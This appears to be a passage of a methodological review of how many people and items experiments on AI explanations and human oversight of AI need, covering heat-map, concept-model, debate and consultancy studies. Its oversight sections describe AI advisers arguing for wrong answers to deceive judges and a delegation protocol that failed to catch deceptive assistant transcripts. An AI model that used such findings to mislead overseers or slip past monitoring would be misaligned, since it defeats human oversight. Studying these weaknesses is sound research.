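Overstated power can also mislead readers about null results. The study by He and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups (p = 0.059). A reader who sees 80% power might conclude that the interfaces barely affect accuracy on loan applications in general, but a study with about 32% power would usually miss a difference of 5.6 points.

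Peters and Carman recommend that journals require a power analysis or another justification of sample size wherever feasible. Both loan experiments already meet that requirement, so the requirement would not solve the problem unless it also covered the number of items. To justify that number, researchers would need an estimate of the item-by-condition variance, which usually requires a pilot study with at least two conditions. The pilot study by He and colleagues had 20 participants, who all worked without AI advice, so it could measure how hard each loan application was but not how much the effect of an explanation differed between applications.

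## Experiments on AI explanations

In a mushroom-picking experiment, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) found that the effects of explanations varied from one mushroom to the next. Neither loan experiment could measure such variation between items. The 501 participants made decisions about mushrooms with an AI's help. Some saw heat maps, some saw pictures of the most similar mushrooms in the AI's data, and some saw visual concepts that parts of the AI's network respond to. The pictures of similar mushrooms generally improved decisions most. Explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or to trust a right one.

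The average result supports a claim about the mushrooms in the experiment, but not necessarily about other mushrooms. Results also differed between mushrooms, which is evidence against any claim that an explanation helps every time. This matters because eating a single poisonous mushroom can kill someone.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, reported an experiment in which 410 people went on a virtual mushroom hunt. *Of Deadly Skullcaps and Amethyst Deceivers* (Hinterreiter, Humer and colleagues, 2023), an overview of three of the team's studies, concluded that visual explanations "can" lead to better-judged trust and better decisions. A few items are enough to support a claim about what can happen. The 2024 paper was more cautious and warned that established methods such as heat maps may help users less than expected.

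### Ten items, three AI errors

An explanation that makes people trust an AI more helps when the AI is right and does harm when it is wrong. Researchers therefore often choose items so that the AI is right on a fixed share of them, such as 70%. This guarantees some errors, but usually only a few, and any conclusion about over-reliance depends entirely on those few items.

Suppose that in the heat-map study the AI was right about X-rays 1 to 7 and wrong about X-rays 8 to 10. The heat map then raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points on the first seven and lowered it by 7.3 points on the last three. The overall gain of 6 points is a weighted average of the two:

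0.7 × 11.7 − 0.3 × 7.3 ≈ 6.0

The researchers' choice of X-rays determines the weights. If the two effects stayed the same, the overall gain would be about 2 points with an AI that was right half the time, and nearly 10 points with one that was right 90% of the time. In practice the effects would probably change too, because people trust an AI less when they notice more errors. The 6-point improvement in accuracy from heat maps therefore depends partly on how often the researchers let the AI be wrong.

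The team might also report that heat maps increase over-reliance, because people accepted the AI's wrong diagnoses 49% of the time with a heat map and 41% without. With 100 people per group, that gap is about 1.8 by-participant standard errors from zero. With 400 per group and the same percentages, the gap would be 3.7 standard errors from zero, and the p-value would be below 0.001.

But the evidence about other AI errors consists of three numbers: −3, −7 and −12. Their mean has a standard error of 2.6 points. With only three items, the cut-off for significance is 4.3 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +4 points.

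Using a mixed-effects model does not make the conclusion valid. With 100 people per group, noise alone would give the three effects a standard deviation of nearly 7 points, and the observed standard deviation is 4.5. The model would therefore probably estimate the item-by-condition variance among these X-rays as zero and give a standard error close to the by-participant one.

There is stronger evidence that the heat map's effect differs between the two kinds of X-ray. The difference is 19 points, or 3.7 standard errors when we calculate from the ten X-rays (p ≈ 0.006). This suggests that the effect depends on whether the AI is right, or on something correlated with that. For example, X-rays that an AI misreads may also be harder for people or produce stranger heat maps.

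Suppose heat maps truly increase acceptance of wrong diagnoses by 10 percentage points on average, and this effect varies between X-rays with a standard deviation of 10 points. With three AI errors and unlimited participants, a valid test would detect the effect only about 18% of the time. With ten errors, it would do so 80% of the time. Getting ten errors takes about 33 X-rays if the AI is right on 70% of them, and 200 if it is right on 95%. Researchers can use fewer X-rays if they deliberately include more errors than users would normally meet.

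Three studies of people's own decisions used very different numbers of errors. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2020) used pictures of meals, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used chest X-rays, and *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) used emails and pictures of birds.

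| Experiment | People | Distinct items | AI wrong on | AI errors per person | Item effects in the main analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, meals | 102 | 24 | 6 | 6 | None |
| Kayser and colleagues, X-rays | 85 | 80 | 24 | 24 | Intercept only |
| Bogani and colleagues, emails | 363 | 30 | 6 | 2 | Intercept only |
| Bogani and colleagues, birds | 342 | 20 | 4 | 2 | Intercept only |

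The experiment with the fewest people had the most AI errors. None of the analyses included an item slope.

### A proxy task and a real decision

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether a proxy task, a convenient way to evaluate explanations, predicts how people behave when making decisions. In the proxy task, 183 people saw a meal and an explanation and predicted a simulated AI's answer about the meal's fat content. In the real task, 102 other people decided whether the fat content was above a given percentage. Of these, 18 had no AI help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw both the recommendation and explanations.

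Each participant who saw explanations saw inductive ones for half of the meals and deductive ones for the other half. Inductive explanations showed four other meals that the AI classed as similar, and deductive explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognized.

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. In the proxy task, 62% preferred the AI with inductive explanations, and people trusted it slightly more (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale). In the real task, 63% preferred the AI with deductive explanations, and people again trusted it more (3.68 against 3.44). Yet when the AI was wrong, people were right more often with the less popular inductive explanations (63% of the time, against 48% with deductive ones).

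One clear case is enough to support the team's conclusion that proxy tasks and subjective ratings may mislead. Both tasks used the same 24 meals, so different pictures cannot explain the reversal. The experiments covered only one pair of tasks and one pair of explanation styles, so they do not measure how often proxy tasks mislead. The team repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Luck in recruiting people is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but the repeats provide little evidence about other meals.

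The preference itself may not be robust. In a third study, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the inductive explanations. In the online experiment, 37% did. If that were the true rate, eight or more out of 11 people would prefer the inductive explanations about 2% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that thinking aloud made people attend to the explanations as they would in the proxy task. The 11 were also mostly graduate students, unlike the online workers.

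The 15-point difference on AI errors comes from six meals. It is 2.6 standard errors from zero in the published test, which accounts only for variation between people. If each meal appeared with both kinds of explanation, for different people, and the advantage of inductive explanations varied between meals with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference would be about 2.1 standard errors from zero. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it would be 1.5. Such variation is plausible. For example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce in one picture, and four photographs of fries beside a plate of churros make the error obvious.

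Another result does not account for differences between *people*. Participants who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, against 68% for those who saw only recommendations (p = 0.02). The test had 2,014 error degrees of freedom, which treats all the answers as independent, even though 84 people gave 24 answers each. Only 19 of them were in the group without explanations. If ability varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 6-point gap would be about 1.6 standard errors from zero instead of 2.3. Recruiting more people would have made this comparison much more precise.

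### Text and heat maps for chest X-rays

In a study of 85 doctors and medical students, Kayser and colleagues found a similar mismatch between liking an explanation and benefiting from it. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, each with a finding suggested by an AI, such as pneumonia. Twenty came with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The team rotated the X-rays so that each appeared equally often in all four conditions. The AI was right on 70% of the X-rays.

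Participants believed they were using four different AI models, though the same model produced every diagnosis. They liked the written explanations best. They estimated that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but when the AI was wrong, people with written explanations were less accurate than people with heat maps (by 6.2 points) or people with both (by 7.3 points). Effects in opposite directions had partly cancelled out, as in the invented example. Kayser and colleagues concluded that written explanations lead to over-reliance and that adding a heat map reduces it.

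Three radiologists had also rated how much correct information each explanation contained, which let the team examine why explanations help on some items and not on others. Correct explanations helped when the AI was right, but made its answer more convincing when it was wrong. When the diagnosis was wrong but the written explanation was relatively correct, people were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. This fits the pattern in the mushroom experiment, but here the team had measured the quality of the explanations separately from people's responses to them.

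In the mixed-effects model, log-odds varied much more between X-rays (variance 0.295) than between participants (0.059). Adding the explanation's type and correctness to the model had reduced the variance between X-rays from 0.400 to 0.295, so these two features accounted for about a quarter of it. The model had no random slopes, so it assumed that, for a given explanation type, explanation correctness and AI correctness, the explanation has the same effect in log-odds on every X-ray.

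Each condition produced about 510 answers to X-rays on which the AI was wrong. A rough calculation that ignores variation between X-rays puts the 7.3-point gap between text alone and text with a heat map about 2.4 standard errors from zero. If the gap varies across the 24 X-rays with a standard deviation of 10 points, that figure falls to about 2.0, and with a standard deviation of 15 points it falls to 1.7. Some of the paper's effects lost significance after a correction for multiple tests, but the benefit of combining text and heat maps remained significant where the explanation's correctness matched the AI's.

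Even so, of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence for a claim about the average over similar items. The claim is limited because the team chose its 80 X-rays from 160, leaving out those on which the radiologists disagreed strongly, and because all the explanations came from one AI system. Later, in the 2025 loan experiment, conversational text from the language-model assistant also seemed to increase over-reliance.

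### Explanations that users can edit

Bogani and colleagues studied a concept bottleneck model, a type of AI that first looks for a few named features, called concepts, and then predicts from those alone. For example, to decide whether an email was fraudulent, it checked for time pressure and requests to open an attachment. To tell two species of sparrow apart, it checked for a striped chest and a white throat.

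The team randomly assigned people to one of four conditions: no AI, the AI's answer alone, the answer with its concepts, or the answer with concepts that people could switch on and off to see whether the answer changed. Each person judged ten items from a larger pool, and the AI was wrong on two of the ten.

| Accuracy | No AI | Answer only | With concepts | With editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
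| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

Neither kind of concept display was significantly better overall than the AI's answer alone. But on emails that the AI got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.047).

That comparison uses six emails. The p-value is corrected for 12 comparisons, so the uncorrected value is about 0.004, or 2.9 standard errors from zero. The model had random intercepts for people and emails but no random slopes. If the benefit of seeing concepts varies between emails with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap is only about 2.1 standard errors from zero, and the corrected p-value is about 0.4. The result is therefore good evidence about these six emails but weak evidence about other errors.

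The team had trouble finding suitable errors by the AI. It classified 92% of its test emails correctly and misjudged only 74 of the 967 that were candidates for the study. After removing near-duplicates and emails whose official label looked doubtful, the researchers kept six of these errors. They also removed senders' addresses so that participants could not ignore the concepts and rely on a suspicious address. This tests the concepts more cleanly but makes the task less like reading real email.

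The gain over working without an AI is better supported because it uses every item. On the 20 bird pictures, the 10-point advantage of editable concepts would still be about 2.7 standard errors from zero if the effect varied between pictures with a standard deviation of 10 points.

Bogani and colleagues also concluded that concept bottleneck models help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to identify, and when people actively use the controls. The first two conditions come from comparing an email task with a bird task. The bird task was less familiar, had more clear-cut concepts, and used pictures instead of text. With only one task of each kind, we cannot tell from the data which of these differences mattered, or whether any did. Wells and Windschitl describe the same problem in studies that compare one man with one woman.

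The result for the third condition depends partly on excluding participants. About a third of those with editable concepts never changed one. When the team excluded them from the bird study, accuracy with editable concepts rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the AI's answer alone (p = 0.049). But people who edit concepts may simply be more careful. The team acknowledges this but notes that the same exclusion did not significantly improve results for emails. This is somewhat reassuring, though careful people may have had less to gain on a task that everyone found familiar. Much of the improvement also came from the four birds that the AI misclassified.

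### Learning to predict the AI

Other experiments test whether explanations teach people how an AI behaves. People who can name the animal in a picture can usually predict an accurate AI's answer by giving the right one, so researchers include many AI errors to separate knowledge of the AI from knowledge of animals.

In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal published an influential test of this kind, *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants studied examples of an AI's answers with explanations, then predicted its answers to new cases. For tables of data, the explanations were hidden during the test, so participants had to rely on what they had learned. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin and colleagues saw two faults in the design. Participants learned the correct answers during training, which could distract them from the AI's behaviour. They also always saw the same material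 without explanations before seeing it with them.

People's predictions also improve with practice, so comparing them before and after people see explanations cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice. A gain in such a study therefore doesn't establish that the explanations helped, even on the tested items. Changing the order for half of the participants would fix this, which adding more participants or items would not do.

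Colin and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each condition its own participants. Of their 1,150 participants, 723 passed all the checks. For each of three sets of images, they split about 240 people between eight groups. Six groups saw heat maps made by different methods, one saw no explanation, and one saw a heat map unrelated to the AI. In each of three rounds, people studied five examples and then predicted the AI's answers to seven new images.

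Each person therefore judged 21 test images. The paper does not report the number of distinct images, but if everyone in a set saw the same ones, the whole experiment used 63. The analysis reduced each person's answers to one score, so it treated the images as fixed.

In the first set, an AI distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, and heat maps helped people discover this. People who saw Grad-CAM, a common type of heat map, predicted the AI's answers correctly 82% of the time on average, against 62% for those given no explanation. Even if everyone saw the same 21 images and the benefit varied between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, this gap would be more than three standard errors from zero. It is therefore good evidence that Grad-CAM helps people predict this AI's answers on similar pictures. It is less certain that the benefit would hold with other training examples,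 since one unusually revealing picture among the first five could help a whole group.

Colin and colleagues scored each explanation method by dividing the accuracy of people who saw its explanations by the accuracy of people who saw none. The methods' rankings changed from set to set.

| Heat-map method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
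| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.02 |

The paper calls SmoothGrad the most useful method. It was the only one that significantly beat having no explanation on two of the three sets. Integrated Gradients and Saliency beat it only for leaves, and Grad-CAM and Occlusion only for huskies and wolves. However, Grad-CAM has the best simple average.

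Generalizability theory gives a more basic reason for doubt. If we treat the three sets as a sample of possible tasks, the methods' average scores differ less than we would expect from how much each method's standing changes between sets. The estimated variance between methods is therefore zero, and so is the relative generalizability coefficient. Six methods and three sets give only a rough estimate, and part of the variation is noise from small groups. Still, the table doesn't support a general ranking of these methods, though it does support the paper's other main conclusion, that their usefulness depends heavily on the task.

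No method helped with the fox task, which the paper describes as a test of whether people can understand an AI's failures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The task used a single pair of categories, kit foxes and red foxes, and had about 30 people per group. If their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, comparing two groups would have 80% power only for a gain of about 11 points, so the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

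Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps fail when they highlight areas that look too similar in the two categories, because a heat map shows which areas of an image influenced the AI but not which features in those areas did. The idea is plausible, and the fox images had high similarity scores (0.378 to 0.410). But Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 for the leaves and still helped significantly, so at least on this measure, there is no simple threshold above which heat maps stop working. A study with more pairs of categories would test the idea better than one with more people judging the same three pairs.

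The paper also found that standard automatic measures of explanation quality did not predict which methods helped people. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. The study compared seven automatic measures with people's ratings. The correlations were generally weak and differed between three datasets. However, the ratings measured whether people liked the explanations, and the experiments with meals and X-rays suggest that this is a poor guide to whether explanations help.

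Their design treats explanations as the sample, so the power analysis counted explanations instead of people. The team grouped a large number of explanations by their scores on the automatic measures and drew 85 at random from across the groups. Each of 167 people rated a batch of 12, so every explanation received about 24 ratings. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study had 80% power to detect only a strong correlation of 0.5 or more. To detect whether the seven measures together explain 15% of the variation in ratings, the team would have needed about 89 explanations per dataset, however many people rated them.

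## Experiments on human oversight of AI

In most of the explanation experiments, dozens or hundreds of people judged the same few items. Many oversight experiments use fewer people and many more questions, because judging a debate takes much longer than looking at a heat map. Often only a handful of people see each question. This design makes false positives from shared items less likely, but the conclusions depend more on who the judges were, which subjects the questions came from, and how often the researchers had an adviser argue for a wrong answer.

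### Debates about stories the judge has not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first positive result for debate on a realistic task. The questions were about science fiction stories and came from QuALITY, a public set of reading-comprehension questions. Two debaters who could read the story argued for different answers and quoted short passages, while the judge saw only the debate. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Nineteen people, most of them from a university debating team, served as both debaters and judges.

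The team collected 413 sessions, including 154 debates between people and 96 consultancies with a human adviser. In the rest, GPT-4 played the debaters or the adviser. Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies. A test of this difference that treats every session as independent gives a p-value of 0.04. One more wrong decision in the debates would have raised it to about 0.06.

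Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the sessions were not fully independent, because several could be about the same story or even the same question. To see whether this mattered, they compared the overall variance of judges' results with the variance within each story and each question. If some stories were much easier than others, results for the same story would be similar, and the variance within stories would be clearly lower than the overall variance.

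| Variance of judges' results | Overall | Within stories | Within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Human consultancy | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Only one of the four comparisons shows a lower variance, and the difference is tiny. It implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.05, meaning that differences between stories account for about 5% of the variance. These estimates are rough because each story had only about three debates and two consultancies. The consultancy figures are still compatible with an intraclass correlation of 0.2.

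We can calculate how much such clustering would change the p-value. If k is the average number of sessions per story and r is the intraclass correlation, clustering multiplies the variance of a protocol's accuracy by 1 + (k − 1)r. With r = 0.1, the variance rises by 19% for debate and 9% for consultancy. Stories that appear under both protocols have the opposite effect on the p-value, because an easy story raises both accuracies. The checks published by Michael and colleagues do not include the number of shared stories, so the table covers the full range of possible overlap.

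| Intraclass correlation | No shared stories | Half of the story differences cancel | All of them cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.033 |
| 0.2 | 0.070 | 0.046 | 0.024 |

The p-value therefore stays between about 0.02 and 0.07. Differences between stories could move the result across the conventional 0.05 threshold in either direction, but they could not turn strong evidence into none, as differences between X-rays can when hundreds of people judge only ten of them. The design also avoids the problem of shared transcripts, because each judge took part in a live debate and a debater's poor performance in it affected only one judgement.

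### Nineteen people and one kind of task

The small number of judges is a more serious limit than the questions. Judges differed in skill, and the best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. Michael and colleagues therefore also fitted a mixed-effects model with random effects for judges, which gave a p-value of 0.0487. If that p-value came from the usual normal approximation, correcting for the small number of judges (at most 19) would raise it to about 0.06. The same 19 people also did the debating, but the model had no random effects for debaters, questions or stories.

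The judges were unusual in that twelve were competitive debaters and six belonged to the research team. They had also been judging debates for months before the team introduced consultancy in June 2023. In the later consultancies, their general experience may have helped them, while their lack of practice with consultancy may have hurt them. More sessions of the same kind would not separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of practice.

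The 2023 experiment tested only one set of debate rules on one kind of question, which further limits its claim. Two earlier experiments also used QuALITY questions, but their debates lasted one or two turns, and they found no significant benefit from debate. Judges in those experiments could skim the story for 90 seconds but could not question the debaters. Whether debate helps with this kind of question can thus depend on the rules.

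Michael and colleagues also suggest that debate works better as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy works worse. With GPT-4 in place of people, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a 2-point disadvantage for debate, compared with a 10-point advantage with people. If all sessions were independent, the standard error of this 12-point difference would be about 8 points, giving a p-value of about 0.13. The comparison also includes only one weak debater, GPT-4, and one group of strong ones, the students. GPT-4 differed from the students in many ways besides skill. For example, it quoted less than half as much new evidence per round, and its training may have made it bad at lying.

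### How often the adviser is wrong

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate, in which GPT-4o acted as both debaters, with consultancy, in which it acted as a single adviser. They recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, to judge whether 121 claims about the disease were true. Over 448 sessions of each kind, judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate and 60.0% with consultancy.

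This difference is about 3.2 standard errors from zero if we treat the sessions as independent. The team's mixed-effects models had a random intercept for people but no effect for claims. Suppose both protocols used the claims about equally often, and debate's advantage varied between claims with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Because there were 121 claims, the difference would still be about 2.7 standard errors from zero, or about 2.4 if the advantage also varied between judges with a standard deviation of 15 points. The result is therefore fairly good evidence about other COVID-19 claims of this kind, but little evidence about other subjects.

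The team's claim that debate helps people with mainstream views more than sceptics is weaker. Debate's advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, and only the larger figure was significant. But the difference between the two groups was not significant when tested directly (p = 0.13).

Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on a choice that both teams made, which was to have the adviser argue for the wrong answer about half of the time. From the results that Rahman and colleagues report, judges were right in 84% of consultancies when the adviser was right and 37% when the adviser was wrong. If these two percentages stayed the same, the overall accuracy of consultancy would rise with the share of right answers:

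accuracy = 37% + 47% × (share of sessions in which the adviser is right)

Judges would be right as often with consultancy as with debate (70%) if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. In the experiment with stories, dishonest advisers deceived judges 40% of the time, which implies that judges were right in about 88% of the consultancies with honest advisers. Consultancy would match debate in that experiment if the adviser were right about 87% of the time.

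As in the heat-map example, these percentages would probably change with how often the adviser is right. Michael and colleagues describe their version of consultancy as a worst case, and it is a sensible test of an AI that is trying to deceive. But the 10-point gap does not apply to an AI that is right 95% of the time. Someone who accepted every answer from such an AI would be right more often than the judges in either debate experiment.

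### A hundred claims on ten topics

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), gave each person only one debate. The team wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Across five protocols, 507 people chose the statement they believed, read a debate or questioned an adviser, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments.

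In the main debate condition, the accuracy of the 92 participants rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and four changed from the right answer to a wrong one. McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, gives a p-value of about 0.003, or 0.028 after the team's correction for multiple tests. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

McNemar's test treats the 92 people as independent. This is nearly true for individual claims. If the team assigned claims at random within each topic, the 92 people judged about 60 different claims, so few people shared one. But about nine people shared each topic, which could make their results related. One topic may be easier to explain than another, or its false side may be easier to argue. The team accounted for people in the same discussion room influencing each other, but did not account for shared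 topics in this test. It used G\*Power to calculate a minimum sample of 200 people, without considering the number of topics.

Carro and colleagues found that AI judges' answers on the same topic had an intraclass correlation of at most 0.04. If people's gains on the same topic were correlated that much, the standard error would rise by about 15%. A test that also accounts for having only ten topics would then give a p-value of about 0.02 before correction for multiple tests and more than 0.05 after it. The 95% interval for the average gain would run from about 3 to 29 points.

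The team did account for topics when it tested whether the benefit transfers to a different claim. Another 89 people read a debate on one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic, and 58.4% were right. The team resampled the ten topics to calculate a 95% interval of 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. An ordinary interval that ignores topics would be about as wide, from 48% to 69%, so the data show no sign of large differences between topics. However, resampling only ten groups typically produces intervals that are too narrow, here by nearly a fifth.

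Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate appears to transfer, mainly because people's final accuracy was similar whether they judged the debated claim or a different one. The interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so a large loss in transfer remains possible.

The data also contain two more tests of the main result, because people in the group-discussion conditions read a debate and answered alone before any discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one condition (127 people) and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other (105 people). The 16-point headline gain is therefore the largest of three. Pooling all 324 people gives a gain of about 10 points, with a 95% interval from 5 to 16 points if participants are treated as independent. With the same intraclass correlation of 0.04 and ten topics, the interval is about 1 to 20 points.

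Even with unlimited people, ten topics would leave a margin of error of about 7 points. Spreading the same 324 people over 30 topics would give a slightly smaller margin.

The choice of topics also makes it unclear what caused the gain. On all ten, the true position was that people had achieved something or were making progress towards it, and the false position was that they had not or could not. Reading a detailed discussion of quantum computers might make people more inclined to believe that they exist, whichever side argues better. Accuracy would then rise on every topic even if debate had not exposed any falsehoods. Wells and Windschitl described this kind of problem, and adding more topics of the same kind would not solve it. Including a few topics on which the sceptical position is true would help to show whether the gain came from debate exposing falsehoods or from detailed discussion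 making claims more believable.

### Leaving the uncertain cases to people

People can also oversee an AI by checking only the answers it is unsure about. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a fact-checking AI. People or the AI judged whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The study drew these sentences from a realistic distribution of answers by Google's Gemini, a clearer population of items than most oversight experiments have.

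The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were more accurate than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Using people's answers for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3% (p = 0.012).

The team chose the confidence threshold that produced this split because it gave close to the highest accuracy on these same 1,918 sentences. This favours a threshold that happens to work well on these particular sentences, which can inflate the measured gain of about 30 sentences. The bias is probably modest, since a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

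*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) avoided this bias by choosing thresholds on 40% of its items and testing them on the other 60%. The items came from existing data sets and ranged from graduate-level science questions to transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. On the 952 test items, combining the answers of people and GPT-5-mini raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of about four items. The tasks and the AI also differed, so the way the thresholds were chosen is only one possible reason for the smaller gain. For the transcripts about deception, the AI's confidence was almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

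Unlike the teams behind the loan experiments, Xu and colleagues calculated in advance how many *items* they needed. Their simulations gave 1,500, but they based the expected effect on the earlier fact-checking study. After observing a 0.4-point gain, they estimated that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size, barely above the 5% false-positive rate.

### Help that stopped working

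Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. They divided participants into ten groups of about 72, one of which worked unaided. Only one kind of help significantly improved accuracy. People who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% without help (p = 0.023).

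With 280 sentences, variation between them is a minor concern. Even if the benefit varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 10 points, this would add a component of only 0.6 points to the uncertainty. The number of comparisons matters more. If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value this low.

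A later wave of the experiment used the same sentences and more people from the same pool, who by then had more practice. Their accuracy without help on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference (p = 0.647), and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate (p = 0.004). Jain and colleagues conclude that the right kind of help changes as people improve. Another possible explanation for the missing benefit is that the first result was at least partly due to chance. Differences between items can't explain it, because both waves used the same sentences.

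The study's highest accuracy, 91.3%, came from combining the AI's answers with those of people who saw the evidence. This was significantly higher than the 89.3% for unaided people, but practice may explain a good part of the 2-point gain. The unaided answers came from the first wave, and the team collected the aided ones later, partly from people who had taken part before. When practised people worked unaided, the combination reached 90.3%. These figures are not exactly comparable, because the number of votes per sentence differed between waves.

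### One person's answer or the majority's

Xu and colleagues analysed their results for low-confidence items in two ways and reached different conclusions. The test set had 122 of these items, and in most conditions three people answered each one. One analysis used every person's answer, and the other used the majority answer for each item. The table shows results for people working unaided, the AI alone, and people who saw the AI's two most likely answers. It also gives the odds ratio for combining unaided people with the AI, compared with people alone, where 1 means no difference.

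| | Each person's answer | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per condition | 366 | 122 |
| People alone | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| AI alone | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| People who saw the AI's two answers | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Odds ratio for combining people and AI | 2.69 | 1.71 |
| 95% interval for the odds ratio | 1.75 to 4.12 | 0.83 to 3.55 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.15 |

Part of the disagreement arises because the first column shows how much one person gains, while the second shows how much a panel of three gains. A panel is more accurate to begin with, so it has less to gain.

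The rest comes from counting the same AI answer more than once. When a combination of people and AI uses the AI's answer for an item, that answer can appear three times, once for each person. If the AI is right about an item and all three people are wrong, the individual analysis records three improvements from one correct AI answer. The team's model had random intercepts for data sets, items and people, but no random slopes, so it treated the three copies as separate evidence.

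The intervals fit this explanation, because the standard error on the log-odds scale is about 1.7 times larger in the majority analysis, close to the factor of √3 expected with a third as many independent answers. A model of each person's answer with a random item slope would be better than either analysis, because it would use all the answers without counting items more than once. With 122 items, it would still detect only large gains. If the combination and the AI alone differed in correctness on a fifth of the items, the standard error of the gain would be about 4 percentage points, and the gain would have to be about 11 points for 80% power.

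The individual analysis also gives an odds ratio of 2.62 for combining unaided people with the AI, compared with the AI alone. But the best accuracy the team lists for this combination is 39.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.07. The regression may have used another rule for choosing between people and AI, which the team tested but left out of that list. As published, the highly significant result is hard to interpret.

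### Effects that differ between tasks

Each debate experiment used one kind of task, but data from Xu and colleagues give some idea of how much the benefit of oversight varies between tasks. Besides showing people the AI's two most likely answers, the team tried delegation, in which the AI split each question into smaller ones, people answered those on which its confidence was low, and the AI assembled a final answer. The table gives majority accuracy on the 122 low-confidence items by source, combining the three sources about deception.

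| Source of items | Items | People alone | With the AI's two answers | With delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search questions (FACTS Search) | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 38% | 56% | 63% |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 28% | 24% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 12 | 50% | 50% | 8% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0% | 18% | 18% |
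| Detecting deception | 17 | 53% | 76% | 0% |

Most of these figures are very noisy, because a single item can change a percentage by up to 9 points, but delegation clearly failed at detecting deception. People working alone were right about nine of the 17 transcripts, and delegation was right about none (p ≈ 0.004). The team found that delegation failed because the AI had split up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and left out the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The instructions for splitting up questions caused this error, so it would probably have affected other transcripts.

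An experiment that used only QuALITY, the source of the questions in the 2023 debates, would not have revealed this failure, because delegation raised the number of right answers on the 16 QuALITY items from six to ten.

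## How often conclusions fail: reanalyses, repeat studies and meta-analyses

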